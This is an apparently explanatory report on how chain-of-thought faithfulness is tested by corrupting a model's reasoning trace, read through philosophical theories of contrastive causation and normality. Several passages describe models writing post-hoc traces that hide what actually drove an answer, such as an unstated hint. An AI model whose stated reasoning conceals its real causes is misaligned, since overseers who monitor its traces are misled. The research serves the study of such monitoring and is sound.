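# Contrastive Causation and the Choice of Corruption in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Tests

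## How a corruption test works

A chain of thought, here called the trace, is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Asking a model to work step by step often improves the answer. The trace also reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers make a central claim that depends on the trace matching the model's internal computation.

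A corruption test checks that assumption by experiment. The researcher changes the model's trace, puts the changed text back into the model's input and checks whether the answer changes. The rationale is that if the answer stays the same without the original reasoning, it probably did not come from that reasoning. The test depends heavily on what the researcher puts in place of the trace.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model produces its answer in the same way, with the trace now part of the input. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a line after the trace asking for the single most likely answer, then read off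 the probability of each option letter. Later work mostly copies these experiments.

Write q for the question, r for the trace and a for the answer. The probability of getting this trace and then this answer is

P(r, a | q) = P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

The equation is a rule of probability, so it holds even if the last factor, P(a | q, r), has the same value whatever r contains. It therefore does not show that the answer depends on the trace. The question stays in the input throughout, and a model can compute its answer directly from it without using the trace. Lanham and colleagues likewise point out that coming before the answer does not make the trace a cause of it. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses terms from mediation analysis to separate the question's indirect effect on the answer, through the trace, from its direct effect, which bypasses the trace.

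Both patterns occur in practice, sometimes in the same model. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced GPT-4's traces with randomised ones. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication problems, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition. Suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt lowered addition accuracy to 82.6%. They describe the addition case as a common-cause structure, in which the question produces the answer and, separately, a trace that explains it.

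Evidence from inside the model supports the same conclusion. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of five small open models at the last token before the trace begins. On most of their tasks, the classifiers predicted the model's answer with an AUC above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They did worst on logical deduction, the task where writing a trace improved accuracy most.

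The researchers want to know how faithful the trace is, meaning how accurately it represents the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human readers cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, because every explanation simplifies and nearly all would fail a yes-or-no standard.

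### The basic measure

The effect of trace r rather than an altered trace r* on answer a is

P(a | q, r) − P(a | q, r*)

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference, in slightly different notation, as one of its measures. If a model gives option (D) a probability of 0.95 with its own trace and 0.60 with the trace cut short, the effect is 0.35. An effect near zero means that the swap made little difference to the probability of that answer.

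The subtraction supports a causal interpretation because the experimenter sets r* and holds q fixed. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same design to test whether a trace causes an answer. A standard language model also has no record of having written a trace apart from the text itself, so pasted text enters the computation exactly as generated text would.

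Many papers report whether the top answer changed, which is a coarser measure. In the invented case above, the top answer may well be unchanged, since (D) still leads at 0.60. Resck and colleagues compared the probability drop, its logarithmic version and the answer change. The three correlated fairly well, at 0.67 or higher for every kind of corruption, but only the probability measures detect a drop that leaves the top answer in place.

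The formula does not fix r*, and Cox and colleagues tried two values on the same five models. On a task about spotting anachronisms, replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of each model's answers, while substituting a trace that argued for the wrong option changed more than half. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a model needs its trace from whether a wrong trace constrains what comes after it.

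### Four ways to corrupt a trace

Lanham and colleagues ran their main tests on a conversational assistant with 175 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice tasks that included grade-school science, algebra word problems and logic questions from a civil-service exam. They sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six, so they were much simpler than the long traces of later reasoning models.

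In one of the algebra questions, 30% of all Huhulians, an invented people, own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four, and the options are .084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. In its trace, the model restated the two facts, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and named choice (D), which was also its final answer.

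*Truncation* cuts the trace off after a given sentence, and the model must then answer immediately. In this example, a cut after the first sentence would leave the model with the restated 30% figure but not the multiplication.

*Filler tokens* replace the whole trace with a run of "..." tokens. The model can still compute at the extra positions but has no reasoning to read, so the test helps show whether a trace helps only by giving the model more room to compute.

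An *inserted mistake* puts an error into one sentence. In the published example a second model rewrote the 24% as 20%. The assistant carried on from there to 6%, which is not among the options, and answered (C), 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues offer this as a case of the model taking the option closest to its result, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.)

In *Paraphrase*, a model rewords the opening of the trace and tries to keep its content. For example, "30% of all Huhulians own at least one TV" might become "three in ten Huhulians have a TV or more". If the trace hides information in its choice of words, rewording should destroy it. The model had no access to the question, so it could not use the rewording to add the right answer.

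### Regeneration, outcome and scoring

In the 2023 design, the four tests differ in more than the value of r*. They also differ in what happens after the edit, what the researchers measure, and which result they treat as evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

| Corruption | Rest of trace regenerated? | Outcome | Result that counts against faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | No | Same answer as with the full trace | The answer stays the same |
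| Filler tokens | No | Accuracy, compared with no filler | Accuracy rises |
| Inserted mistake | Yes | Same answer as with the original trace | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrase | Yes | Accuracy, compared with the original trace | Accuracy falls |

Regeneration means letting the model write the rest of the trace afresh after the edit, instead of asking for the answer at once. It changes the second term of the formula. If r* is now only the edited opening and s is a possible continuation, the term becomes an average over continuations, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

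Σₛ P(s | q, r*) × P(a | q, r*, s)

In practice, researchers sample continuations instead of computing the sum. The edit can then affect the answer indirectly, through the text the model writes next, as when the false 20% led the assistant to write a false 6%. The model can also correct the error as it continues. A model that reaches (D) in only 80% of fresh attempts will sometimes abandon (D) by chance after a harmless edit, so a raw count of changed answers overstates the edit's effect. For paraphrase, Lanham and colleagues plot a baseline of how often two independently sampled traces end in the same answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead corrupts a step and deletes everything after it, which keeps both the original conclusion and any new correction out of the input.

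The choice of outcome matters because a corruption can change answers without changing accuracy. If it turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right in a set of 100 questions, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers have changed. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation should account for a model's errors as well as its successes. Accuracy does suit the filler and paraphrase tests of Lanham and colleagues, which were meant to find out where the performance gain from a trace comes from. For that purpose, their filler test compares filler with an empty trace, and neither condition includes the model's actual reasoning. Later researchers often use the same corruption differently. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the trace with a single "..." and scores the trace as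 faithful if the prediction changes and unfaithful if it does not.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) give the usual reason for treating a changed answer as evidence of faithfulness. The change indicates that the reasoning plays a causal role, and so is more likely to reflect how the model really got its answer. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve the content of the trace, so the answer should stay the same. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states this convention, with answers expected to change under every corruption except paraphrase. But Resck and colleagues found that their paraphrases altered the traces substantially and changed the answer twice as often as their inserted mistakes did. They therefore reclassified paraphrase as a form of corruption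 and counted a changed answer as a sign of reliance on the trace, which raises the faithfulness score where the usual convention would lower it.

Studies use the same label for different corruptions. For truncation, Resck and colleagues keep only the first third of the trace, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes truncating one third of it, and Lanham and colleagues cut it after each sentence in turn. To introduce a "mistake", Lanham and colleagues rewrite a sentence, while Resck and colleagues replace one word with its antonym.

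### Dependence and faithfulness

At best, all four tests measure whether the answer depends on the trace, which is evidence about faithfulness but does not establish it. Barez and colleagues list causal dependence as one of four conditions for faithfulness. The others are that the individual steps are relevant, that the reasoning is sound, and that the trace is complete, meaning it discloses every critical cause of the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call a trace necessary if perturbing it changes the answer. They note that a necessary trace can still omit something in the prompt that mattered.

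Suppose the Huhulian question came with a remark that a professor had guessed 24%. Because of the remark, a model might write a trace that argues for 24% without mentioning the professor, and then take its answer from the trace. Deleting the trace may well change the answer, in which case the trace passes the test. But a reader of the trace would still be wrong about why the model said 24%.

The inference can also fail in the other direction. Reasoning is post-hoc when the model produces it after the conclusion is settled, and Lanham and colleagues accept that such reasoning may still be faithful. If a model immediately recalls a fact and then writes a trace reporting it, the trace may describe the model's process correctly even though removing it doesn't change the answer.

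Jia and colleagues found this gap in real models. They took exam questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer and used four other language models to judge whether the hint's influence was stated in the trace. The judges found it stated in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Yet blocking the answer's access to the trace changed the answer probabilities less in Qwen3-8B. Acknowledging a hint is only one part of faithfulness, and a gradient-based measure of dependence did rank the two models as expected. But the blocking measure, which did not, closely resembles removing the trace and observing how the answer changes.

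Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check a trace against the model's real reasoning because they have no separate access to that reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say the same of their own results. Lanham and colleagues therefore offer each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and they do not claim that their list of failures is complete. Without that access, they also cannot say how to weigh the tests against each other.

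## Contrastive causation: a cause is a cause relative to an alternative

Whether one event caused another can depend on what would have happened in its place. Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* (2013) gives the example of a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Setting the switch to local rather than broken caused them to arrive, because they would otherwise have derailed. Setting it to local rather than express did not cause them to arrive, because they would have arrived anyway, but it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

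The switch was set once and the passengers arrived once, so only the alternatives differ between these answers. Jonathan Schaffer concludes that the alternatives are part of the causal relation. The thesis of his *Contrastive Causation* (2005) is that causation has four places:

c rather than C* causes e rather than E*

Here c is the actual cause, e is the actual effect, and C* and E* are non-empty sets of events that did not happen. If each set has only one member, c* and e*, a rough test is that the claim is true if e* would have occurred had c* occurred. The claim "Local rather than broken caused an arrival rather than a derailment" passes because the broken setting would have led to a derailment.

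Corruption tests fit this form closely. The model's own trace is c, the text that replaces it is c*, the original answer is e and some other answer is e*. Lanham and colleagues do not describe their tests this way, so the comparison is this report's analysis. It works because, as the philosopher James Woodward says in a passage Schaffer quotes, manipulating a cause means changing it to some specific alternative, and the result depends on which one. This is true even of deleting the trace, because the model then receives a question followed directly by a request for the answer, which is an input like any other.

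### Five problems

*Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) lists five paradoxes that Schaffer claims to solve. They concern absences, fragility, extensionality, selection and transitivity.

Absences are a problem because it is unclear how something that did not happen can cause anything. If a gardener watches television and the flowers wilt, his failure to water them does not seem to be an event. Schaffer takes "his failure to water them" to refer to what the gardener did, with watering as the contrast. On this account, watching television rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than bloom.

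An event is fragile if even a slight difference would have made it a different event. If a death one hour later would have been a different death, then anything that delays a death by an hour is a cause of death. Specifying the contrast removes the need to decide how fragile a death is. Something that delays a death from eleven to noon causes death at noon rather than at eleven, but it does not cause death rather than survival.

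The paradox of extensionality arises when two descriptions of one event seem to have different causes. The tennis player John McEnroe tenses up and serves awkwardly. His tension caused him to serve awkwardly, but it does not seem to have caused him to serve. Yet there was only one serve. Schaffer's explanation is that being tense rather than calm made the serve awkward rather than graceful, but did not affect whether he served or stood still.

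Selection is the habit of calling one factor the cause and the rest background conditions. Forest rangers blame a fire on lightning and take the oxygen for granted. Hilary Putnam imagines visitors from Venus, who might blame the oxygen instead. On Schaffer's account, the two groups differ because only the Venusians have an alternative to oxygen in mind.

Transitivity is the principle that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. In a well-known counterexample, a dog bites off a terrorist's right forefinger, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press and the press caused the explosion, but the bite does not seem to have caused the explosion. Schaffer replies that the two causal claims contrast the press with different alternatives. The bite caused the man to press with his left forefinger rather than his right, while the bomb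 exploded because he pressed the detonator rather than walking away.

Something similar can happen when a model corrects an inserted mistake. Suppose a researcher changes 24% to 20% in the Huhulian trace, and the model then writes that the figure should be 24% and answers 7.2%. The mistake caused the correction and the correction caused the right answer, but it would be odd to say that the mistake caused the right answer. This is because the two causal claims compare the correction with different alternatives. The mistake caused the model to write a correction rather than continue as it originally had, while the answer depended on writing a correction rather than calculating with 20%.

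### Contrasts for the cause, the effect or both

Other philosophers put a contrast on only one side. Hitchcock, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996), puts it on the cause. If Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer, her moderate smoking raised her risk relative to not smoking but lowered it relative to heavy smoking. Hitchcock denies that moderate smoking has any causal relevance to cancer apart from such comparisons. In *Farewell to Binary Causation* (1996), he argues that several difficulties in theories of causation have a common source, and notes that most of those theories treat causation as a relation between two things.

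Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) inspired the view that the contrast belongs to the effect. He was writing about explanation, and people often want to know why one thing happened rather than another. In Schaffer's example, John kisses Mary. John's boldness may explain why he kissed her rather than waving goodnight, but it does not explain why he kissed Mary rather than Billy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) gives a reason for assigning contrasts to both causes and effects. In a chain of causes, the effect at one link is the cause at the next. When one domino knocks over a second, which knocks over a third, the fall of the second is both an effect and a cause. If only causes or only effects had contrasts, that fall would have a contrast in one role but not in the other.

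The contrast on the effect side is easy to overlook in a multiple-choice test. The Huhulian question has four wrong options. If a corrupted trace leads the model to answer 15.6%, the original trace caused it to answer 7.2% rather than 15.6%. That result does not show that the original trace kept the model from answering 24%. Counting changed answers treats all four wrong options as a single contrast.

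### One trace and four alternatives

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that after its full trace, a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to 7.2%, the right answer to the Huhulian question. The researcher then replaces the whole trace in four different ways, each time asking for the answer immediately, without regeneration.

| Contrast case | P(7.2%) | Effect | Contrastive claim |
|---|---|---|---|
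| No trace | 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | The trace rather than no trace raised the probability of 7.2% by 0.05. |
| Filler | 0.55 | 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 | The trace rather than filler raised it by 0.40. |
| Mistake | 0.10 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | The trace rather than a mistaken trace raised it by 0.85. |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 | The trace rather than a paraphrase raised it by 0.01. |

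All four claims can be true together because each gives the difference between 0.95 and the probability under a different alternative. Two would conflict only if they gave different probabilities for the same alternative under the same conditions.

The results seem to conflict only when the alternative is left out. A researcher who only deleted the trace might report that the answer hardly depends on the reasoning, while one who only inserted a mistake might report that it depends heavily on the reasoning. The experiments support only the longer versions in the table, which include the alternative. This invented model can nearly always find the answer without a trace, but it also tends to follow a wrong trace when it has one.

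The filler result shows why it helps to compare the alternatives with each other. The 0.40 effect is the sum of two differences:

0.40 = (0.95 − 0.90) + (0.90 − 0.55) = 0.05 + 0.35

Removing the reasoning accounts for 0.05 of the 0.40 drop, and adding the filler accounts for the other 0.35, so it would be wrong to attribute this model's whole drop to the missing reasoning. Filler also resembles Jane's moderate smoking, because it lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.35 relative to no trace but raises it by 0.45 relative to the mistaken trace.

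Schaffer's rough test concerns what would have happened, but these numbers are probabilities. If the model always gives its most likely option, its answer is still 7.2% when the trace is removed, replaced with filler or paraphrased. Only the mistake changes the answer, so only the mistake passes his test. On a probabilistic theory such as Hitchcock's, smaller changes in probability matter too.

### When the alternative is a whole class

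Researchers usually want to make claims about a kind of corruption, such as inserted mistakes in general, so the comparison is with a contrast class, a set of alternatives taken together. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and Contrast Classes*, argues that a causal claim about such a class is well defined only in what he calls uniform cases. In these cases, either every member of the class would lead to one of the effect alternatives, and the claim is true, or none would, and it is false. If only some would, the claim has no definite truth value until someone narrows the class.

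Weber and De Bal use guinea pigs to defend contrastive claims in genetics. Animals with the gene pairs BB and Bb are black, and those with bb are white. A white animal would have been black with either of the other pairs, so "bb caused it to be white" is true whichever alternative one has in mind. A black animal with BB would have been white with bb, but still black with Bb. Weber and De Bal call it confusing to say, without naming an alternative, that BB caused its colour. In Northcott's terms, the class of alternatives to BB is not uniform.

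Inserted mistakes can likewise differ in whether they change the answer. Suppose that a model multiplies whatever figure it finds in the Huhulian trace by 30% and picks the nearest option. If the researcher changes 24% to 52%, the product is 15.6%, which is a wrong option. If the researcher changes it to 25%, the product is 7.5%, and the nearest option is still 7.2%. The model uses the false figure both times, but only the first edit changes the answer. The claim that the correct figure rather than a mistaken one caused the answer 7.2% is therefore not well defined for the class of all mistakes, but it is well defined for mistakes that bring the product closer to another option than to 7.2%.

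Northcott does not require the reverse, that every effect alternative result from some member of the contrast class, although Schaffer does. In Northcott's example, a defence minister's appointment leads to a budget of $1 billion, and any other candidate would have obtained less. The appointment caused a higher budget, even if there is some lower figure that none of the other candidates would have obtained. On Northcott's account, a researcher who counts any wrong option as a changed answer to the Huhulian question does not need to find, for each of the four wrong options, a mistake that leads to it.

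His definition covers deterministic cases. Where an alternative could have led to more than one outcome, he suggests that causation would presumably depend on the outcomes' relative probabilities. A researcher working with probabilities can also average the effects. The average in the table is a definite number, about 0.33, but it isn't close to three of the four effects. It also depends on which alternatives are included. Adding three more paraphrases, each with an effect of 0.01, would lower the average to about 0.19 without any change in the model.

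The phrase "without its trace" has the same weakness, because it could mean an empty trace, filler or any other text. Philosophers call this the problem of disjunctive factors. Hitchcock (1993) responded to it in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* by proposing that causal claims convey information about a conditional probability function. In a corruption test, that function gives the probability of the answer for each text that could appear in the trace's place. A single effect size is the difference between two of these probabilities.

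### A pattern across many alterations

In *Causation as Influence* (2000), David Lewis compared a cause with a range of alterations rather than a single replacement. An alteration is a slightly different version of an event or an alternative similar to it. One event influences another if, across a substantial range of fairly close alterations of the first, there are corresponding changes in whether, when or how the second occurs. Throwing a rock influences the shattering of a bottle because a harder, later or wider throw would have produced a different shattering or none. On this theory, as Hitchcock summarises it in *Of Humean Bondage* (2003), one event causes another if a chain of such influences connects them.

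An influence can be too weak to count as a cause. A distant planet's gravity changes the rock's path very slightly, but Lewis did not think this made the planet a cause of the shattering.

A corruption test built on this idea would change the trace in steps. In the Huhulian example, a researcher could replace 24% with 16%, 25%, 52% and 80%. The products are 4.8%, 7.5%, 15.6% and 24%, and the nearest answer options are 4.67%, 7.2%, 15.6% and 24%. If the model's answers follow that series, it is probably calculating with the figure in the trace. If every edit leads to the same wrong answer, the edits may just be disrupting the model. A single inserted mistake cannot distinguish between these explanations, since it would change the answer in either case.

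The four corruptions in the table do not form a scale like this. A paraphrase and a trace with one wrong figure are fairly close to the original, but a row of dots is much further away. Lewis also did not think that removing an event completely is an alteration that always matters. A researcher who followed him might therefore give less weight to filler and deletion than to small edits. That researcher would have to choose a range of alternatives instead of a single one, and other researchers could disagree about the range too.

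### The case for a two-place relation

Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, defend the traditional view that causation relates two things, a cause and an effect. They agree that a cause makes a difference. But they hold that the circumstances of the case, and not what people happen to be discussing, determine which alternatives are relevant. For two distinct events that both occur, their definition is roughly this:

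c causes e if there is at least one relevant alteration of c that would have led to something significantly different from e.

One such alteration is enough, and alterations that make no difference do not count against the claim. In Montminy and Russo's main example, an assassin considers putting 10 mg of poison in a victim's coffee but puts in 5 mg, and either dose would have killed. If people discussing the death are comparing 5 mg only with 10 mg, then on Schaffer's account they could truly say that putting in 5 mg was not a cause of the death. Montminy and Russo point out that no one would be tempted to say this. The option of no poison still matters, even if nobody has mentioned it.

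They explain "rather than" as something speakers imply. If someone says that Socrates's drinking the hemlock *at noon* caused his death, the stress leads listeners to infer that drinking it at another time would not have killed him. That implication is false, so the sentence sounds false even though it is true.

Montminy and Russo also argue that some contrastive examples change the facts. In one example, an assassin shouts "Fire!" to his partner, and the intended victim hears it, ducks and survives. Northcott describes two versions. In the first, a crowd was about to carry the victim out of range, so the shout made no difference. In the second, the assassins had a clear view and had planned a silent signal, so the shout saved him. A two-place theory can give different verdicts here because the situations differ. This objection does not apply to the invented test above, where the model, question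 and original trace stay the same.

Montminy and Russo do not discuss language models, but their definition would settle part of the conflict between corruption test results. If the mistaken trace is a relevant alteration, its effect of 0.85 makes the original trace a cause of the answer. The researcher who deleted the trace and found an effect of 0.05 could not then conclude that the trace had no causal role. The paraphrase, like the 10 mg dose, is an alternative that leads to the same outcome, which does not show that the original was not a cause.

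However, this makes it very easy for a trace to count as a cause. In the anachronism task of Cox and colleagues, replacing the trace with one that argued for the wrong option changed far more answers than replacing it with an ellipsis. If one successful alteration is enough, the original trace was a cause in every case where the answer changed, including many where the model did not need it. Researchers who want to know how far an answer relied on the reasoning still have to look at the effect of each alteration separately.

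Montminy and Russo could exclude the mistaken trace as irrelevant. The verdict would then depend on whether the smaller effects, such as 0.05 and 0.40, are significant, and they accept that some cases have no definite answer. Either way, the dispute over which corruption to use would become a dispute over which alterations are relevant, and their criterion for relevance relies partly on what is normal. Their view therefore settles whether the trace is a cause, but it only redescribes the disagreement about how much the trace matters.

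Schaffer replies to explanations of this kind that "Setting the switch to local rather than express caused the passengers to arrive" sounds false, rather than true but irrelevant, and that people are willing to deny it outright. Montminy and Russo answer that people also deny true sentences when they mean something narrower. A parent who tells a child with a scraped knee "You're not going to die" means that the scrape won't kill the child, not that the child will never die. The evidence from ordinary speech doesn't seem decisive for either side.

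The case for the contrastive view is stronger in experiments than in ordinary speech. Schaffer admits that he does not know how an ordinary causal sentence supplies both of its contrasts. In a corruption test, the researcher supplies them by choosing the replacement text and deciding what counts as a different answer. Both sides can then accept that the trace rather than no trace raised the probability by 0.05. They disagree only about the shorter sentence, "the trace caused the answer". Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* would not try to settle that disagreement, because it argues that many causal relations are worth studying and that searching for a single correct one is futile.

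Stating the contrast does not show whether it is useful. Weber and De Bal discuss Schaffer's example of a lifeguard who naps while a boy drowns. A court wants to know whether napping rather than paying attention caused the death. It does not care whether napping rather than leaving to smoke a cigarette caused it, because the lifeguard would have neglected his duty either way. The law specifies what he should have been doing, but researchers have no comparable rule for what should replace a trace.

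## Normality: which alternatives count

In Schaffer's example, the flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them instead of watching television, so it seems natural to blame him. But they would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, and almost nobody would blame her. Stating the contrast does not distinguish the two cases, because what the Queen did instead of watering the flowers caused their death just as much as the gardener's watching television did.

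Many philosophers answer that the gardener watering the flowers is a normal alternative, because it is his job and he usually does it, and that the Queen watering them is not. If they are right, a causal claim depends both on what would have happened under each alternative and on how normal that alternative is. This might give corruption tests a rule for which replacement texts should count, which the four-place account does not provide.

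One version of the idea assigns each variable a default. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, defines the default as the value we would expect if we knew of no intervening cause, and calls other values deviant. Being alive is the default for most people, but in the story of Lazarus the default is being dead, because he will stay dead unless Jesus intervenes. Hitchcock adds a rule of thumb that actions requiring bodily movement are deviant. By that rule, not watering is the default for both the gardener and the Queen, so the difference between them must come from what each usually does or ought to do. In a corruption test, his definition would make the model's own trace the default and every corrupted trace deviant, since the corrupted text is there only because a researcher intervened.

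### Witnesses and the normality ordering

Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add normality to a formal definition of causation. In their version of the flower case, a homeowner is away in hot weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Three variables describe the case (N replaces the paper's W here, to keep W free for later):

- H = 1 if the weather is hot, 0 if it is cool
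- N = 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, 0 if not
- D = 1 if the flowers die, 0 if they live

A structural equation gives the value of one variable for every setting of the others, including settings that someone imposes from outside:

D = H × (1 − N)

In the actual case H = 1 and N = 0, so D = 1.

Halpern and Hitchcock start from a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that leaves normality out. On that definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets these conditions:

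- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in the actual case.
- AC2(a): [X = x′, W = w] ¬φ. For some other value x′ of X and some setting w of a group of side variables W, φ would be false.
- AC2(b): [X = x, W′ = w, Z′ = z*] φ. With X back at x, φ stays true for every subset W′ of the side variables set to w and every subset Z′ of the remaining variables held at their actual values z*.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no part of it meets AC1 and AC2 alone.

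The side variables matter when a cause has a backup. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink and the victim dies, but a second assassin would have poisoned it if the first had not. The victim would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the second assassin put nothing in the drink, the death does depend on the first assassin's poison. AC2(b) limits which such settings are acceptable and keeps the second assassin's mere readiness from counting as a cause.

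A world is an assignment of values to all the variables in the model except background conditions. A witness is a world that shows AC2(a) holds. In the flower case, the hot weather and the neighbour's omission are both causes so far. The witness for the hot weather is the world (H = 0, N = 0, D = 0), and the witness for the neighbour's omission is (H = 1, N = 1, D = 0).

Halpern and Hitchcock then rank worlds by normality. They write s ⪰ s′ when s is at least as normal as s′, and s ≻ s′ when it is strictly more normal. Some pairs of worlds are incomparable, for example when each is more typical than the other in some respect. The new requirement, which they add to AC2(a), is

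s(X = x′, W = w) ⪰ s(actual)

A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. This requirement reflects a finding by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people who imagine an event being undone tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives the example of a man who leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic. People blame the traffic rather than his failure to leave at 5:20.

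Halpern considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than the actual world but decided this was too strong. If a candidate wins an election by six votes to five, each of the six votes should count as a cause of the victory. But if all voting patterns are equally normal, no alternative is more normal than the actual one, so the strict requirement would rule out all six votes as causes.

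Under the weaker requirement, the neighbour's omission is a cause only if watering the flowers would have been at least as normal as not watering them. It would have been if she had promised to water them, but not if she was out of town and had promised nothing. By the same reasoning, the gardener's failure to water the flowers counts as a cause and the Queen's does not.

The remaining causes can also be graded by normality. A witness is best if no other witness is more normal. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be more willing to call something a cause the more normal its best witness is relative to those of rival candidates. This helps explain why people say a match caused a fire but do not mention the oxygen. A world without the lit match is perfectly normal, while a world without oxygen is very abnormal. If the fire broke out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen,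 people would be willing to call the oxygen a cause.

### What usually happens and what ought to happen

"Normal" has a statistical sense, meaning usual or close to average, and a prescriptive sense, meaning in line with a rule or standard. The standard may be moral, legal, a company policy, or one of proper functioning, such as how an engine should work. Standards of proper functioning fit a language model best, since we can say that its reasoning went wrong without blaming it.

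An experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock describe, separates the two senses. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors ought to buy their own. In practice, both groups typically take them. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that Professor Smith caused the problem, but −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant. Frequency doesn't explain the gap, because both groups typically take pens.

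Halpern and Hitchcock leave open which sense of normality should matter. They cite Hitchcock and Knobe's suggestion in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that people use causal claims to identify good targets for corrective intervention. On that view, the choice depends partly on one's purpose. An engineer correcting faulty reasoning may care most about what a trace ought to contain, while someone predicting a model's behavior in use may care more about what the model usually writes.

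The ranking below applies Halpern and Hitchcock's ideas to the corruptions used by Lanham and colleagues, who do not rank them by normality. It assumes a question hard enough that the model often makes errors and a truncation that leaves only the first sentence. The statistical ranks are estimates, which a researcher could check by measuring how likely the model is to write each text.

| Corrupted trace | Statistical rank | Prescriptive rank |
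|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1: the model could easily have used these words | 1: still correct and complete |
| Inserted mistake | 2: the model often makes errors like this | Below truncation: contains a false statement |
| Truncation | 3: the model rarely stops so early | 2: correct but incomplete |
| Filler tokens | 4: the model almost never writes this | Below truncation: contains no reasoning |

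Filler and the mistake are not ranked against each other in the prescriptive column because they violate different standards. Filler gives no reason, and the mistake gives a bad one. A researcher who thinks that false statements are worse than missing ones would rank the mistake last.

The statistical and prescriptive readings differ most on the mistake. A fluent arithmetic error can be both common and improper, like the professor's habit of taking pens. Suppose truncation, filler and a mistake would each change a model's answer. The best witness for the trace is then the world with the mistaken trace on the statistical reading, but the world with the truncated trace on the prescriptive reading. Two researchers with the same data could therefore choose different tests as the most informative.

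### When no alternative is normal enough

The requirement that a witness be at least as normal as the actual world is a problem when the actual trace is normal. In the Huhulian example, the invented model's most likely answer changed only when the researcher inserted a mistake, so only the world with the mistaken trace is a witness. If the original trace was correct and of a kind the model usually writes, the mistaken one is less normal on either reading. The witness then fails the requirement, so the trace does not count as a cause of the answer.

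This seems wrong, because the model would have followed the mistaken trace to a different answer. The problem arises whenever the original trace is normal and every text that would change the answer is less normal. If the trace already contains an error, correcting it makes the trace more proper, so on the prescriptive reading the error can count as a cause of a wrong answer. Sound reasoning could then not cause right answers, even though faulty reasoning could cause wrong ones.

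A referee worried that, on Halpern and Hitchcock's account, a typical event could never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. They reply that the structural equations already contain every dependence, normal or not. They think actual causation is a narrower notion that people use to assign responsibility after the fact, and that it is useful partly because it is selective. This reply is reasonable for oxygen, but a researcher running a corruption test usually wants to know whether the answer depends on the trace, and can read that from the equations without any normality ranking.

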